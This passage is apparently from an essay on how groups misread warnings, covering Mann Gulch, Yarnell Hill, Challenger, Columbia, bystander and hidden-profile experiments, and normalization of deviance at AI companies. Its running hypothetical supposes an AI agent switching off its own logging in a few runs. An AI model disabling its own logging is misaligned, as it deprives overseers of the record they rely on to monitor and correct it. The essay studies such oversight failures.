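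Respectful interaction means trusting other people's reports, reporting honestly, and taking one's own perceptions seriously. Weick contrasted it with the runway collision at Tenerife, where a copilot suspected that another airliner was in the way but said nothing as his captain began to take off. At Mann Gulch, respectful interaction would have required Dodge to tell the crew what he had seen in the "death trap" and why they were now walking to the river. It would also have required any man who disliked the look of the flames to say so while Navon was photographing them.

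Teams need to form habits like these before an emergency. Weick cited a study of airline crews in which the best captains spent more time building the team when it first met. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority, not competence, so he would be glad to hear about anything they noticed. The same remark would suit the manager of an AI team, because wisdom and respectful interaction both help people question an explanation they have already accepted. Improvisation and virtual roles would have mattered mainly once the men were running.

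### How well the story holds up

Weick took his facts from Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*, published in 1992. He defended the book as evidence on the grounds that Maclean had combined interviews, archives, visits to the gulch and mathematical models. But Maclean started work almost 28 years after the fire. When Sallee and Rumsey went back to the gulch with him in 1978, they were less accurate about what happened before they reached safety than about what came after. Weick's theory depends on what the men were thinking during that earlier period, and there is very little evidence of this for the 13 who died.

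Even the times are uncertain. One of the other watches from the site read 5:42, and a member of the inquiry team had persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and Jansson to change their testimony about the times. Rothermel warned that his reconstruction of the last minutes consisted of estimates that nobody could verify. However, he calculated the fire's speed from the fuel, slope and wind, without relying on Harrison's watch.

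Thomas Basbøll, a persistent critic of Weick's scholarship, reread Maclean and found that his account differed from Weick's. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), he pointed out that smokejumpers at the time called every fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire". The phrase reflected a general attitude rather than a judgment about this fire, and the Forest Service had made control by 10:00 a.m. its policy in the 1930s. More damagingly for Weick, Maclean reported that after about an hour in the gulch the men gave up hope of finishing by morning, because attacking the fire from the rear would take longer. Basbøll could find no passage in which they ignored clues, and he noted that the fire turned deadly when the terrain hid it from them.

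The point about the general attitude weakens Weick's argument less than it may seem to. Weick himself wrote that the crew believed all fires were 10:00 fires, and a habit of expecting small fires can mislead people as easily as a mistaken judgment about one fire. But if the men had already dropped that expectation, it cannot have persisted despite the evidence, as he claimed.

The crew had two beliefs, that they would finish by morning and that the fire would not hurt them, and Weick's critics and defenders can easily misunderstand each other if they confuse the two. On Maclean's evidence, the crew abandoned the first. They seem to have kept the second much longer, since Rothermel reports that both Sallee and Rumsey said the crew was not worried about safety when Dodge caught up with them at 5:40. So the crew held a benign reading until a few minutes before the disaster, although it was not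 quite the one Weick described.

It is harder to say whether the crew should have given up the harmless explanation sooner. They were walking into a strong headwind, and Dodge could see the fire burning faster than before. But Sallee's reasons for thinking it harmless were sensible, and the crew could not see the most important fact, which was that the lower gulch was on fire. Jansson had reached the mouth of the gulch by boat at about 5:00 and estimated winds there of 20 to 30 miles an hour, with gusts to 40. He tried to walk up to the crew, who had no working radio. This looks more like uncertainty, in Daft and Lengel's sense, than equivocality, because a single message about the fire in the lower gulch would have settled the matter.

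Weick's account of the tools has held up less well. In *hang on to your tools* (2009), Basbøll pointed out that Weick had given two incompatible versions of it. In 1993, Weick wrote that the men lost their identity because they dropped their tools. In an article three years later, he wrote that the fire caught them because they had failed to drop them. A summary of a later paper by Weick also lists unwillingness to drop heavy tools as a critical mistake at Mann Gulch. The physical evidence is against the claim that the men kept their tools. According to the official report, which Rothermel cites, all the tools lay within a circle 100 feet across.

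That circle also suggests that the crew was still together and obeying Dodge at 5:53. Rothermel adds that Sallee and Rumsey had moved up to stay close to him after the turn, and that at least some of the men stopped at the escape fire to watch and listen. He thinks they paused for 15 seconds at most. They may have rejected the order simply because they had so little time to understand a new idea. Sallee and Rumsey did misunderstand it. They thought the escape fire was meant to shield them from the main fire, and they climbed its right-hand side and lived. Hellman went up the left-hand side, which put him between the two fires.

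Basbøll also objected that Weick had blamed a dead foreman for 13 deaths. Weick did write of "multiple failures of leadership", but he allowed that the cause might have been poor training or the culture of the time. He also allowed that even the best leaders can fail when a structure collapses.

In *A Demonstration*, Basbøll set out to show that sensemaking played no decisive role in the deaths. The subtitle of Rothermel's paper, which calls the fire a race that couldn't be won, seems to support him. But Rothermel's figures leave some room for Weick's account. On those figures, the crew may still have had time to escape when they turned, though probably not by the time they dropped their tools. They took about eight minutes to cover the first 450 yards after the turn. If they had dropped their tools at once and moved at the 360 feet a minute they managed later, they would have covered that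 distance in less than four minutes and reached the site of the escape fire about four minutes earlier. The rock wall was 100 to 140 yards from there, and they could have climbed to it in time at a third of that speed. It is doubtful that tired men could have kept up the faster pace in that heat, and they would still have had to find the crevice. But Rothermel himself suspected that they did not hurry at first because they had not realized how serious their situation was.

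Some evidence also suggests that a group's structure can keep people alive. In August 1985, the Butte fire in Idaho trapped 73 firefighters. They were badly frightened, but they stayed together, followed orders and kept in radio contact, and all of them survived. They also had reflective shelters, survival training and cleared safety zones larger than football fields, so the comparison with Mann Gulch is imperfect. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and zones.

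Weick does not seem to have answered these criticisms of the Mann Gulch article in print. Foss (2010), in *Pomo Periscope XX*, linked to a reply by Weick to a more general paper of Basbøll's, but the discussion there was about another of Weick's stories, in which lost soldiers find their way with the wrong map. Basbøll had accused Weick of plagiarizing that story from a poem. Basbøll (2009) complained that Weick had distorted his source on Mann Gulch, but made clear that he was not accusing him of plagiarism there.

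Other scholars have applied different theories to the fire. In *Ecological sensemaking* (2011), Gail Whiteman and William Cooper reanalyzed it, focusing on how people make sense of landscapes and natural processes. Their focus fits Rothermel's remark that the men may not have recognized how the change from timber to grass would affect the fire's speed. In *Sensemaking revisited*, Holt returned to Weick's reading of Maclean to argue that people make sense of things through mood as well as categories and stories.

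### Yarnell Hill and the revision of enactment

On 30 June 2013, a wildfire at Yarnell Hill in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots. They had been safe on ground that had already burned, but they left it to walk to a ranch that they also considered safe. A ridge hid the fire's approach, and the fire caught them a quarter of a mile short of the ranch. Like Dodge's crew, they died on the way to a place they had reason to think was safe. But they were a fully trained crew who worked together throughout the season, so Weick's point about a hastily assembled group does not explain their deaths.

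Parrish, Clark and Holloway, in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (2020), used the case to revise Weick's account of enactment. Researchers had mostly studied what happens after people single something out for attention. Parrish and colleagues studied what comes before, and argued that a large fire can change its surroundings, including the weather, faster than people can interpret them. People have to start again with each change, so they never reach a settled understanding. Parrish and colleagues called this a "trigger trap". They thought it most dangerous where conditions are volatile and the operation is complex, as at Yarnell Hill, where hundreds of firefighters shared a few crowded radio channels. Mann Gulch was volatile but involved only one crew.

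A slower version could happen at an AI company that replaces its model every few weeks. The engineer might have to start again with a new agent before she found out what was wrong with the old one.

The evidence for the trap is limited, because Parrish and colleagues worked only from the official investigation and published books and interviewed nobody who was there. Early closure also explains some of their details better than the trap does. At 2:02 p.m., forecasters warned of possible thunderstorms with winds of 35 to 45 miles an hour, which did not arrive. At 3:26, they warned of winds of 40 to 50. The crew may have taken the second warning for another false alarm. Or they may have mistaken a smaller wind shift at about 3:50 for the one in the forecast. The dangerous winds did not reach the southern end of the fire until 4:30. In either case, the crew would have settled on an explanation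 too soon, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to settle on one.

The commanders' mistake is closer to one that could happen in an office. The crew had radioed that they were on burned ground, and the commanders assumed they would stay there. The crew then moved without clearly reporting where they were going, possibly to keep the radio free for others. A tanker aircraft with 11,400 gallons of retardant was circling nearby while the firefighters died, but its crew did not know where they were or whether they needed help. Parrish and colleagues suggested appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view and automatically sending every firefighter's GPS position to the commanders. Unlike a rule about speaking up, the automatic signal would have worked even if nobody on the hillside thought there was anything to report.

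## Challenger and Columbia: engineers and managers facing a known anomaly

NASA's engineers had years to study the faults that destroyed two space shuttles, whereas the crews at Mann Gulch and Yarnell Hill had little time and could not see the fire that was about to kill them. The engineers had found each fault, measured it and discussed it in formal meetings before the accident. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of foam had knocked a hole in its left wing during launch. Seven astronauts died in each accident.

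### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup, sealed each joint between the cases. A layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the trouble to a test in 1977. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that pressure would close the joint at ignition. The test showed that the joint opened, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and NASA kept the basic design.

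Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings in flight, but it did on the second mission. The table lists the most important episodes. "Field joints" are the ones crews assembled at the launch site, and one failed on *Challenger*. The nozzle joint is at the bottom of the booster.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inch | Did not report it at the next top-level readiness review |
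| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Called it a "technical issue" and accepted that more erosion was possible |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Called it an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
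| October 1985 | 75°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints | Did not mention it at the next top-level review |

Reclassifying the joint did not stop managers from relying on its backup seal. In December 1982, Marshall moved the joint from category "1R", for critical parts with a backup, to category "1", for critical parts without one. The shuttle's rules required a backup, so NASA had to grant a waiver, which it did less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who was involved in approving the waiver, told the commission that he had still expected two working seals on most flights. In early 1985, more than two years after the change, managers were still citing "redundancy" as a reason to fly.

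They also relied on Thiokol's calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring that had sealed. A laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inch would still hold, which left a margin of about 5 percent, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inch. Then the nozzle ring on the April 1985 flight lost 0.171 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation did not apply to a ring that had never sealed. Engineers concluded that the putty had hidden the bad seal during a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch, and that a test at 200 pounds would have exposed it. This explanation came with a repair and was the "separate and local" kind that Vaughan described.

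The leak test was a likely cause of the damage. Air from the test blew holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through the holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, both told the commission they had known of the connection. They accepted more erosion to be more confident that each ring could seal. This is a clear case of enactment, because the engineers' own precaution produced some of the evidence they then had to interpret.

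In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a repair. The commission's chairman asked Russell why, and he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone entered the problem as closed.

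### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were worried, so the company arranged a teleconference with Marshall, which began at about 8:45 p.m. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from testimony. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that the cold would harden their rubber rings, which would then take longer to move into place. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the flight at 53°F, which had left the grease between two rings as black as coal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch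 below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

One participant pointed out that soot had also passed an O-ring at 75°F. Another asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy thought the primary O-ring would still seal. He also objected to introducing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and acknowledged he might have said the limit could delay the shuttle until April.

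Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

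Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the reversal until days afterward. Boisjoly remembered it the same way. Boisjoly also agreed with Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case will lose, so the choice of which side has the burden of proof may decide the outcome before anyone presents evidence.

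Thiokol's request may also have mattered. In a shorter call at 5:45 p.m., the company had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. In the later call, it instead recommended a minimum temperature, which Mulloy took to be a new rule for every launch. A delay of a few hours is easier to accept on weak evidence than a rule that might ground the shuttle for months.

Senior managers then heard little or nothing of these doubts. Soon after the teleconference, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, about the booster recovery ships. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter resolved at his own level. At 5 a.m., Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. There was also no independent check, because nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference,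 as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel under a layer of insulating foam. NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but it shed foam from the start. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), technicians replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles after the first flight in 1981. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

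NASA had several labels for problems like foam loss. An "in-family" problem was one that NASA had met before, analyzed and understood. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. "Not a safety-of-flight issue" meant that the problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. After a large piece of foam came off the tank's left bipod ramp in 1992, one NASA office classified the loss as an accepted risk and another as not a safety-of-flight issue, although these labels contradict each other. Foam came off that ramp on about 10 percent of flights, so the problem hardly met the definition of an accepted risk.

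The last warning before *Columbia* came in October 2002, when foam from the same ramp hit a booster on another shuttle. NASA had classed every earlier loss of foam it knew of from the ramp as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. This time, managers didn't use that label and only asked the tank office to find the cause. They let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

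At a readiness review that month, the tank office argued that foam had never caused serious damage and that the risk was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". It also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would stay intact. It got this figure partly by leaving out three known losses and by counting the ramp on the right, which had never lost foam.

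### Sixteen days in orbit

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA teaching case (2013). Analysts saw the strike on film the next day. No camera showed the point of impact clearly, so Bob Page, who led their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military and agreed to look into it.

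Other managers had largely made up their minds by then. That same afternoon, before any analysis had started, a log entry recorded that the contractors would not work on the foam strike over the holiday weekend. The reasons listed were the toughness of the wing's leading edge and an earlier analysis suggesting that the shuttle could land safely even with a hole in it.

Some Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. Earlier engineers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was at least 400 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had overstated the damage in tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the leading edge, they used a similar formula based on ice. It predicted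 a hole if the debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios it struck at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not break through because it was lighter than ice. Each correction was defensible, but together they led the engineers to a reassuring conclusion despite two alarming results, and no test had covered a case like this.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, raised the strike at a meeting on 21 January. She said there was not much anyone could do about it, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether the earlier argument for flying with foam loss had been sound, because the next mission would rely on it. Later that morning, she wrote to her boss that this argument "was lousy then and still is". This fits Weick's suggestion that people are slow to perceive a threat when they think they can do nothing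 about it.

The engineers analyzing the strike also wanted pictures, and the board later counted three separate requests. On 22 January, Ham tried to find out who needed them, heard of no official requirement, and ended the inquiry to the military without asking the engineers. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. Like Thiokol's engineers, the team was now expected to show that there was danger before it could get evidence that might help it do so.

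On 24 January, the team presented its work to the manager of the engineering support room. One slide described the test data as indicating "conservatism", and only its last lines showed how far the strike was outside the range of those tests. The manager told Ham's team that the engineers expected no burn-through and no threat to the crew. The foam had actually hit the leading edge. When investigators fired a similar piece at a leading-edge panel that July, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

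In the 2005 book chapter "The Recovery Window", Amy Edmondson, Michael Roberto and colleagues used this period to develop the idea of a recovery window, which opens when a threat appears and closes when it is too late to prevent the accident. They argued that organizations facing an ambiguous threat tend to look for confirmation that all is well, partly because of habits of thought, group pressure and hierarchy. They recommended that an organization deliberately overreact for a while by assuming the threat is real, running quick experiments, and sending people to find out more.

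The board described a scenario in which NASA might have rushed another shuttle into orbit to rescue *Columbia*'s crew, but only if it had found the damage early. Pictures might not have shown the hole clearly, but they could have helped NASA tell which explanation was right, something more calculations with Crater could not do. NASA had handled a debris strike better in 1988. After film showed debris hitting *Atlantis*, mission control had the crew inspect the shuttle on the second day with a camera on its robotic arm. *Columbia* did not carry the arm on its last flight.

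### Sincere belief or pressure?

In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argued that the teleconference followed the same rules as earlier reviews. Marshall's managers expected numbers, as they always had, but Thiokol offered an engineer's judgment and a limit that did not fit all of its own data. On her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, finding that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's own history, the commission's view was that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

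Several documents support Vaughan's account. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver, said that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had". Aldrich found that the booster office had not classified erosion as an anomaly, so the office filed no anomaly reports about it. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice suggests that he was not determined to launch whatever the risk.

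The Thiokol memos from 1985 are harder for her to explain. In July, Boisjoly warned his vice president of a "catastrophe of the highest order" and wrote that the company had been mistaken to fly without fear of failure. In an August briefing, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In October, another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted to the commission that he had not said so to the right people. If everyone had come to see erosion as normal, the engineers' memos should have been as calm as the August briefing.

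The two readings therefore seem to describe different people. Vaughan's account fits Marshall's managers well, and probably most of the engineers until early 1985. After that, some of Thiokol's engineers no longer believed the harmless explanation but could not get their employer to act on their doubts. Even so, Boisjoly did not oppose every launch, and he testified that the secondary ring's performance in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

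There is plenty of evidence of pressure in the *Columbia* case, but it is indirect. NASA had promised to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but other employees said there was, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed those employees. Ham's messages suggest how pressure may have worked. She saw that the argument for flying was weak but treated this mainly as a problem for the next launch.

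The board also devoted a chapter, *History As Cause*, to the parallels between the accidents, and attributed both to the normalization of deviance. This is weaker support for Vaughan than it appears, because she worked for the board and helped write the chapter.

### What hindsight adds

Perrow's objection that accident investigations leave out the systems that did not fail applies here too. Weeks's remark implies that other parts of the shuttle worried him more than the boosters did, but no commission had reason to reconstruct the meetings where managers accepted those risks. So nobody can say whether NASA accepted the O-ring risk more carelessly than it accepted the many other risks that caused no accident.

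Organizations also keep poor records of anomalies they consider harmless. NASA didn't know about two of the foam losses from the left bipod ramp until the board asked it to look through old pictures. Five of the seven known losses happened on *Columbia*. The board concluded that more were known from *Columbia* because it had carried a suitable camera more often than most of the other shuttles, not because of anything special about the shuttle itself.

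The warning in the temperature data was clearer in hindsight. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged joints, and these showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. Excluding one flight whose boosters sank, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones by chance is about 1 in 250.

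But this count covers only field joints. With the nozzle joints in the commission's table included, ten of the 19 warmer flights had damage too, and the odds of such a pattern arising by chance rise to about 1 in 9. There was good reason to focus on field joints, because in August 1985 Thiokol had called them the greatest risk. The field-joint pattern also holds in just the 15 flights after NASA raised those joints' leak-test pressure to 200 pounds, where the odds are about 1 in 90. Still, an engineer that evening, without the commission's knowledge of which kind of joint had failed, would have had to choose the right joints and think to include the flights without damage.

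The engineers had a simpler argument that did not depend on finding a pattern. They wanted to launch only at temperatures within NASA's experience, and the joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* launched, 22 degrees below the previous minimum. Memos and log entries written before the accidents are better evidence than testimony because the people who wrote them did not know the outcome, but investigators still chose which ones to quote.

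### From NASA to AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are in a position like NASA's before *Challenger*. They look for four mechanisms in that accident, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The first is production pressure, which in AI comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from past success, as when a company treats good test results and an uneventful release as proof that a model is safe. The third is structural secrecy, which they also find between safety teams, product teams and executives at AI companies. The fourth is weak independent oversight, which they argue exists in AI because companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

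They think the burden of proof has shifted in AI exactly as it did at NASA. That is plausible, but they support it with general works on competition in AI and have no record of a meeting like the one on 27 January 1986. They acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that the full evidence for such a process appears only after a failure. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about these risks than NASA did, and that the departures of safety researchers and changes in safety policies could equally be signs of organizations learning under difficult conditions.

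One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing danger is to track when it revises its safety policies. If it is learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing, they should follow competitors' moves. This could be useful, but a competitor's new model may also bring new safety information, in which case both explanations predict a revision at the same time.

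The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, though weaker than it feels, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call this inference logically invalid. With 95 percent confidence, 24 safe flights under similar conditions rule out only a chance of disaster above about 12 percent per flight. The 112 flights that the tank office cited in 2002 lower that limit to about 2.6 percent, or 1 in 38, which is still a terrible risk. An AI company with thousands of uneventful runs can rule out much smaller risks, but only for the same model doing the same kind of work. It would repeat the tank office's mistake about the ramp if it applied that record to a new model as though nothing had changed.

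The analogy is weakest on what counts as deviance. NASA's design did not allow the rings to erode, so anyone could see that accepting 0.053 inch of erosion relaxed the standard. AI companies have no agreed description of how a model normally behaves, and Barkett and colleagues admit that the line between a worrying anomaly and ordinary behavior is often unclear. That makes a gradual lowering of standards harder to notice. It is also harder to prove, because a critic first has to show that there was a standard.

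NASA had a specification, and its engineers could measure the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but they still disagreed about what it meant. AI developers have an advantage over NASA, which could not repeat the flight of January 1985. The engineer with the three short logs can rerun her jobs a hundred times and change one thing at a time.

An AI company could also write specifications for some behavior. If it had a rule that no agent may switch off its own logging, three cases in 4,000 runs would count as three violations, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to sign a waiver. NASA had such a system, and Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times in a row. The officials who approved the Challenger launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, so a company that copied the system would need to send each waiver to someone outside the team that requested it.

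## Experiments on groups that face unclear warnings

Psychologists can run experiments on groups, much as the engineer can with her three jobs. They put many groups in the same unclear situation, change one thing for a randomly chosen share of them, and count how often each kind of group gets it right. Nobody can do this with the *Challenger* teleconference, for example by rerunning it with a safety officer on the line.

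### Smoke in a waiting room

The best-known of these experiments is in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They invited male students at Columbia University to discuss life at a city university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire first. While the students wrote, smoke puffed into the waiting room through a vent. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for them to report it.

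Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 went out and reported the smoke, half of them within about two minutes of noticing it. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The remaining 24 sat in eight groups of three, with no actors. Someone reported the smoke in three of the groups, and only one of the 24 students reported it in the first four minutes.

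If each person in a group of three had acted as students did when alone, at least one would be expected to report the smoke in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in 38 percent. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent, but even 76 percent is well below 98.

Afterward, the students who had stayed in the room said they had not been sure what the smoke was, but had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Some thought the experimenters had pumped in smog to imitate a city, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The explanations varied, but none gave the students a reason to get up. Most of these students also said they had paid little attention to how the others reacted.

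FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching resource, gives two ways other people could have had this effect. In diffusion of responsibility, people think somebody else will act. In social inhibition, the presence of others makes people slower to respond, especially when they are uncertain. The smoke experiment fits the second better, because the smoke threatened everyone in the room. A student had his own reasons to leave, but seeing three calm faces led him to think he didn't need to. Weick thought the men at Mann Gulch had reassured one another in much the same way.

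Darley and Latané isolated diffusion of responsibility in a different experiment. Each participant sat alone and heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Nobody could see how anyone else was reacting. Before the victim's microphone went dead, 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

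In the logging case, if three engineers see the short logs in a shared chat and none of them comments, each may conclude from the others' silence that the logs are unimportant. Or each may think the logs are important but assume that someone else has opened a ticket. Naming one person to deal with odd logs should help in the second situation, but it may not do much in the first, because that person will also have seen that nobody else seemed worried.

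Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the bystander experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis with more than 7,700 participants. They confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect is weaker when the emergency is clearly dangerous. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten. A street fight is easy to recognize, so the presence of others seems to do the most harm when people are still working out whether anything is wrong.

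The students who stayed put were also right in one respect, since the smoke was harmless because the experimenters had made it, but the experiment measured whether people checked.

### Facts that only one person knows

Everyone in the smoke experiment could see the same smoke, but people in an organization usually hold different pieces of the evidence. Meetings are supposed to bring those pieces together. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether they do.

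The experimenters wrote profiles of three imaginary candidates for student body president, with 16 facts about each. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones. Students read about the candidates, met in groups of four and chose one. In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other 38, each member read only part, selected to make A look worse than he was. Every member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each member. The four members together had the complete profile. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

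Fifteen of the 18 fully informed groups (83 percent) chose A, compared with 7 of the 38 other groups (18 percent). The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information, but the warning made little difference.

Stasser and Titus had predicted this from a simple model of conversation. A fact is more likely to come up if more people know it, because any one of them may mention it. If each of four members mentions any fact he knows with a probability of 30 percent, a fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time, and a fact that only one knows, 30 percent. People also tend to remember and put forward what supports the candidate they already prefer. Most members of the partly informed groups had known the winner's good points from the start. After the discussions, they recalled more of these than before but had not learned more of his bad points.

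The candidate who began with the most support nearly always won. In 25 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, three of the four members initially favored the same candidate, and that candidate won in 24 of those 25. The seven partly informed groups that picked A all had at least two members who had favored him from the start. These results suggest that one well-informed doubter is unlikely to change a group's decision.

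The participants were students earning course credit, and they had nothing to lose by choosing badly. A was "best" only in having more of the qualities that other students had rated as desirable. But the finding held up when Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment on group decisions, summarizes their results. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. According to the same summary, larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what they all knew, without necessarily deciding better.

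Longer meetings may not help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that every member already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many facts they discussed that just one member had known.

A group may fail even when its members share every fact. In *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) identified three problems. Members bargain over their preferences instead of exchanging information, they talk mostly about information that they all already have or that fits their preferences, and they give too little weight to new facts that contradict what they think. The third problem can also affect someone reading alone. In experiments that removed the first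 two by giving individuals all the facts, so many people kept their first choice that almost half of all groups would still have failed.

An AI company could easily create a hidden profile by accident. Suppose the infrastructure, safety and product teams all know that the logging software has failed before. One person on each team also knows a different fact: that the three jobs ran on machines where logging worked normally, that all three handled passwords, or that the agent had never issued this command before its last update. In a meeting, all three teams can discuss the old logging bug, and they will probably agree that it is the explanation before anyone mentions the other facts.

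### Near misses

People also have to interpret past events, including near misses, which would have ended badly if not for luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because they count near misses as successes.

In their first study, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission and rated his performance. His decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a problem by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. This was true both of students and of NASA employees and contractors.

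The second set of studies looked at what people do next. Participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm might wreck it. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also got a final paragraph about earlier near misses, as shown in the screens that Dillon and Tinsley published. People who read that paragraph were more likely to drive on.

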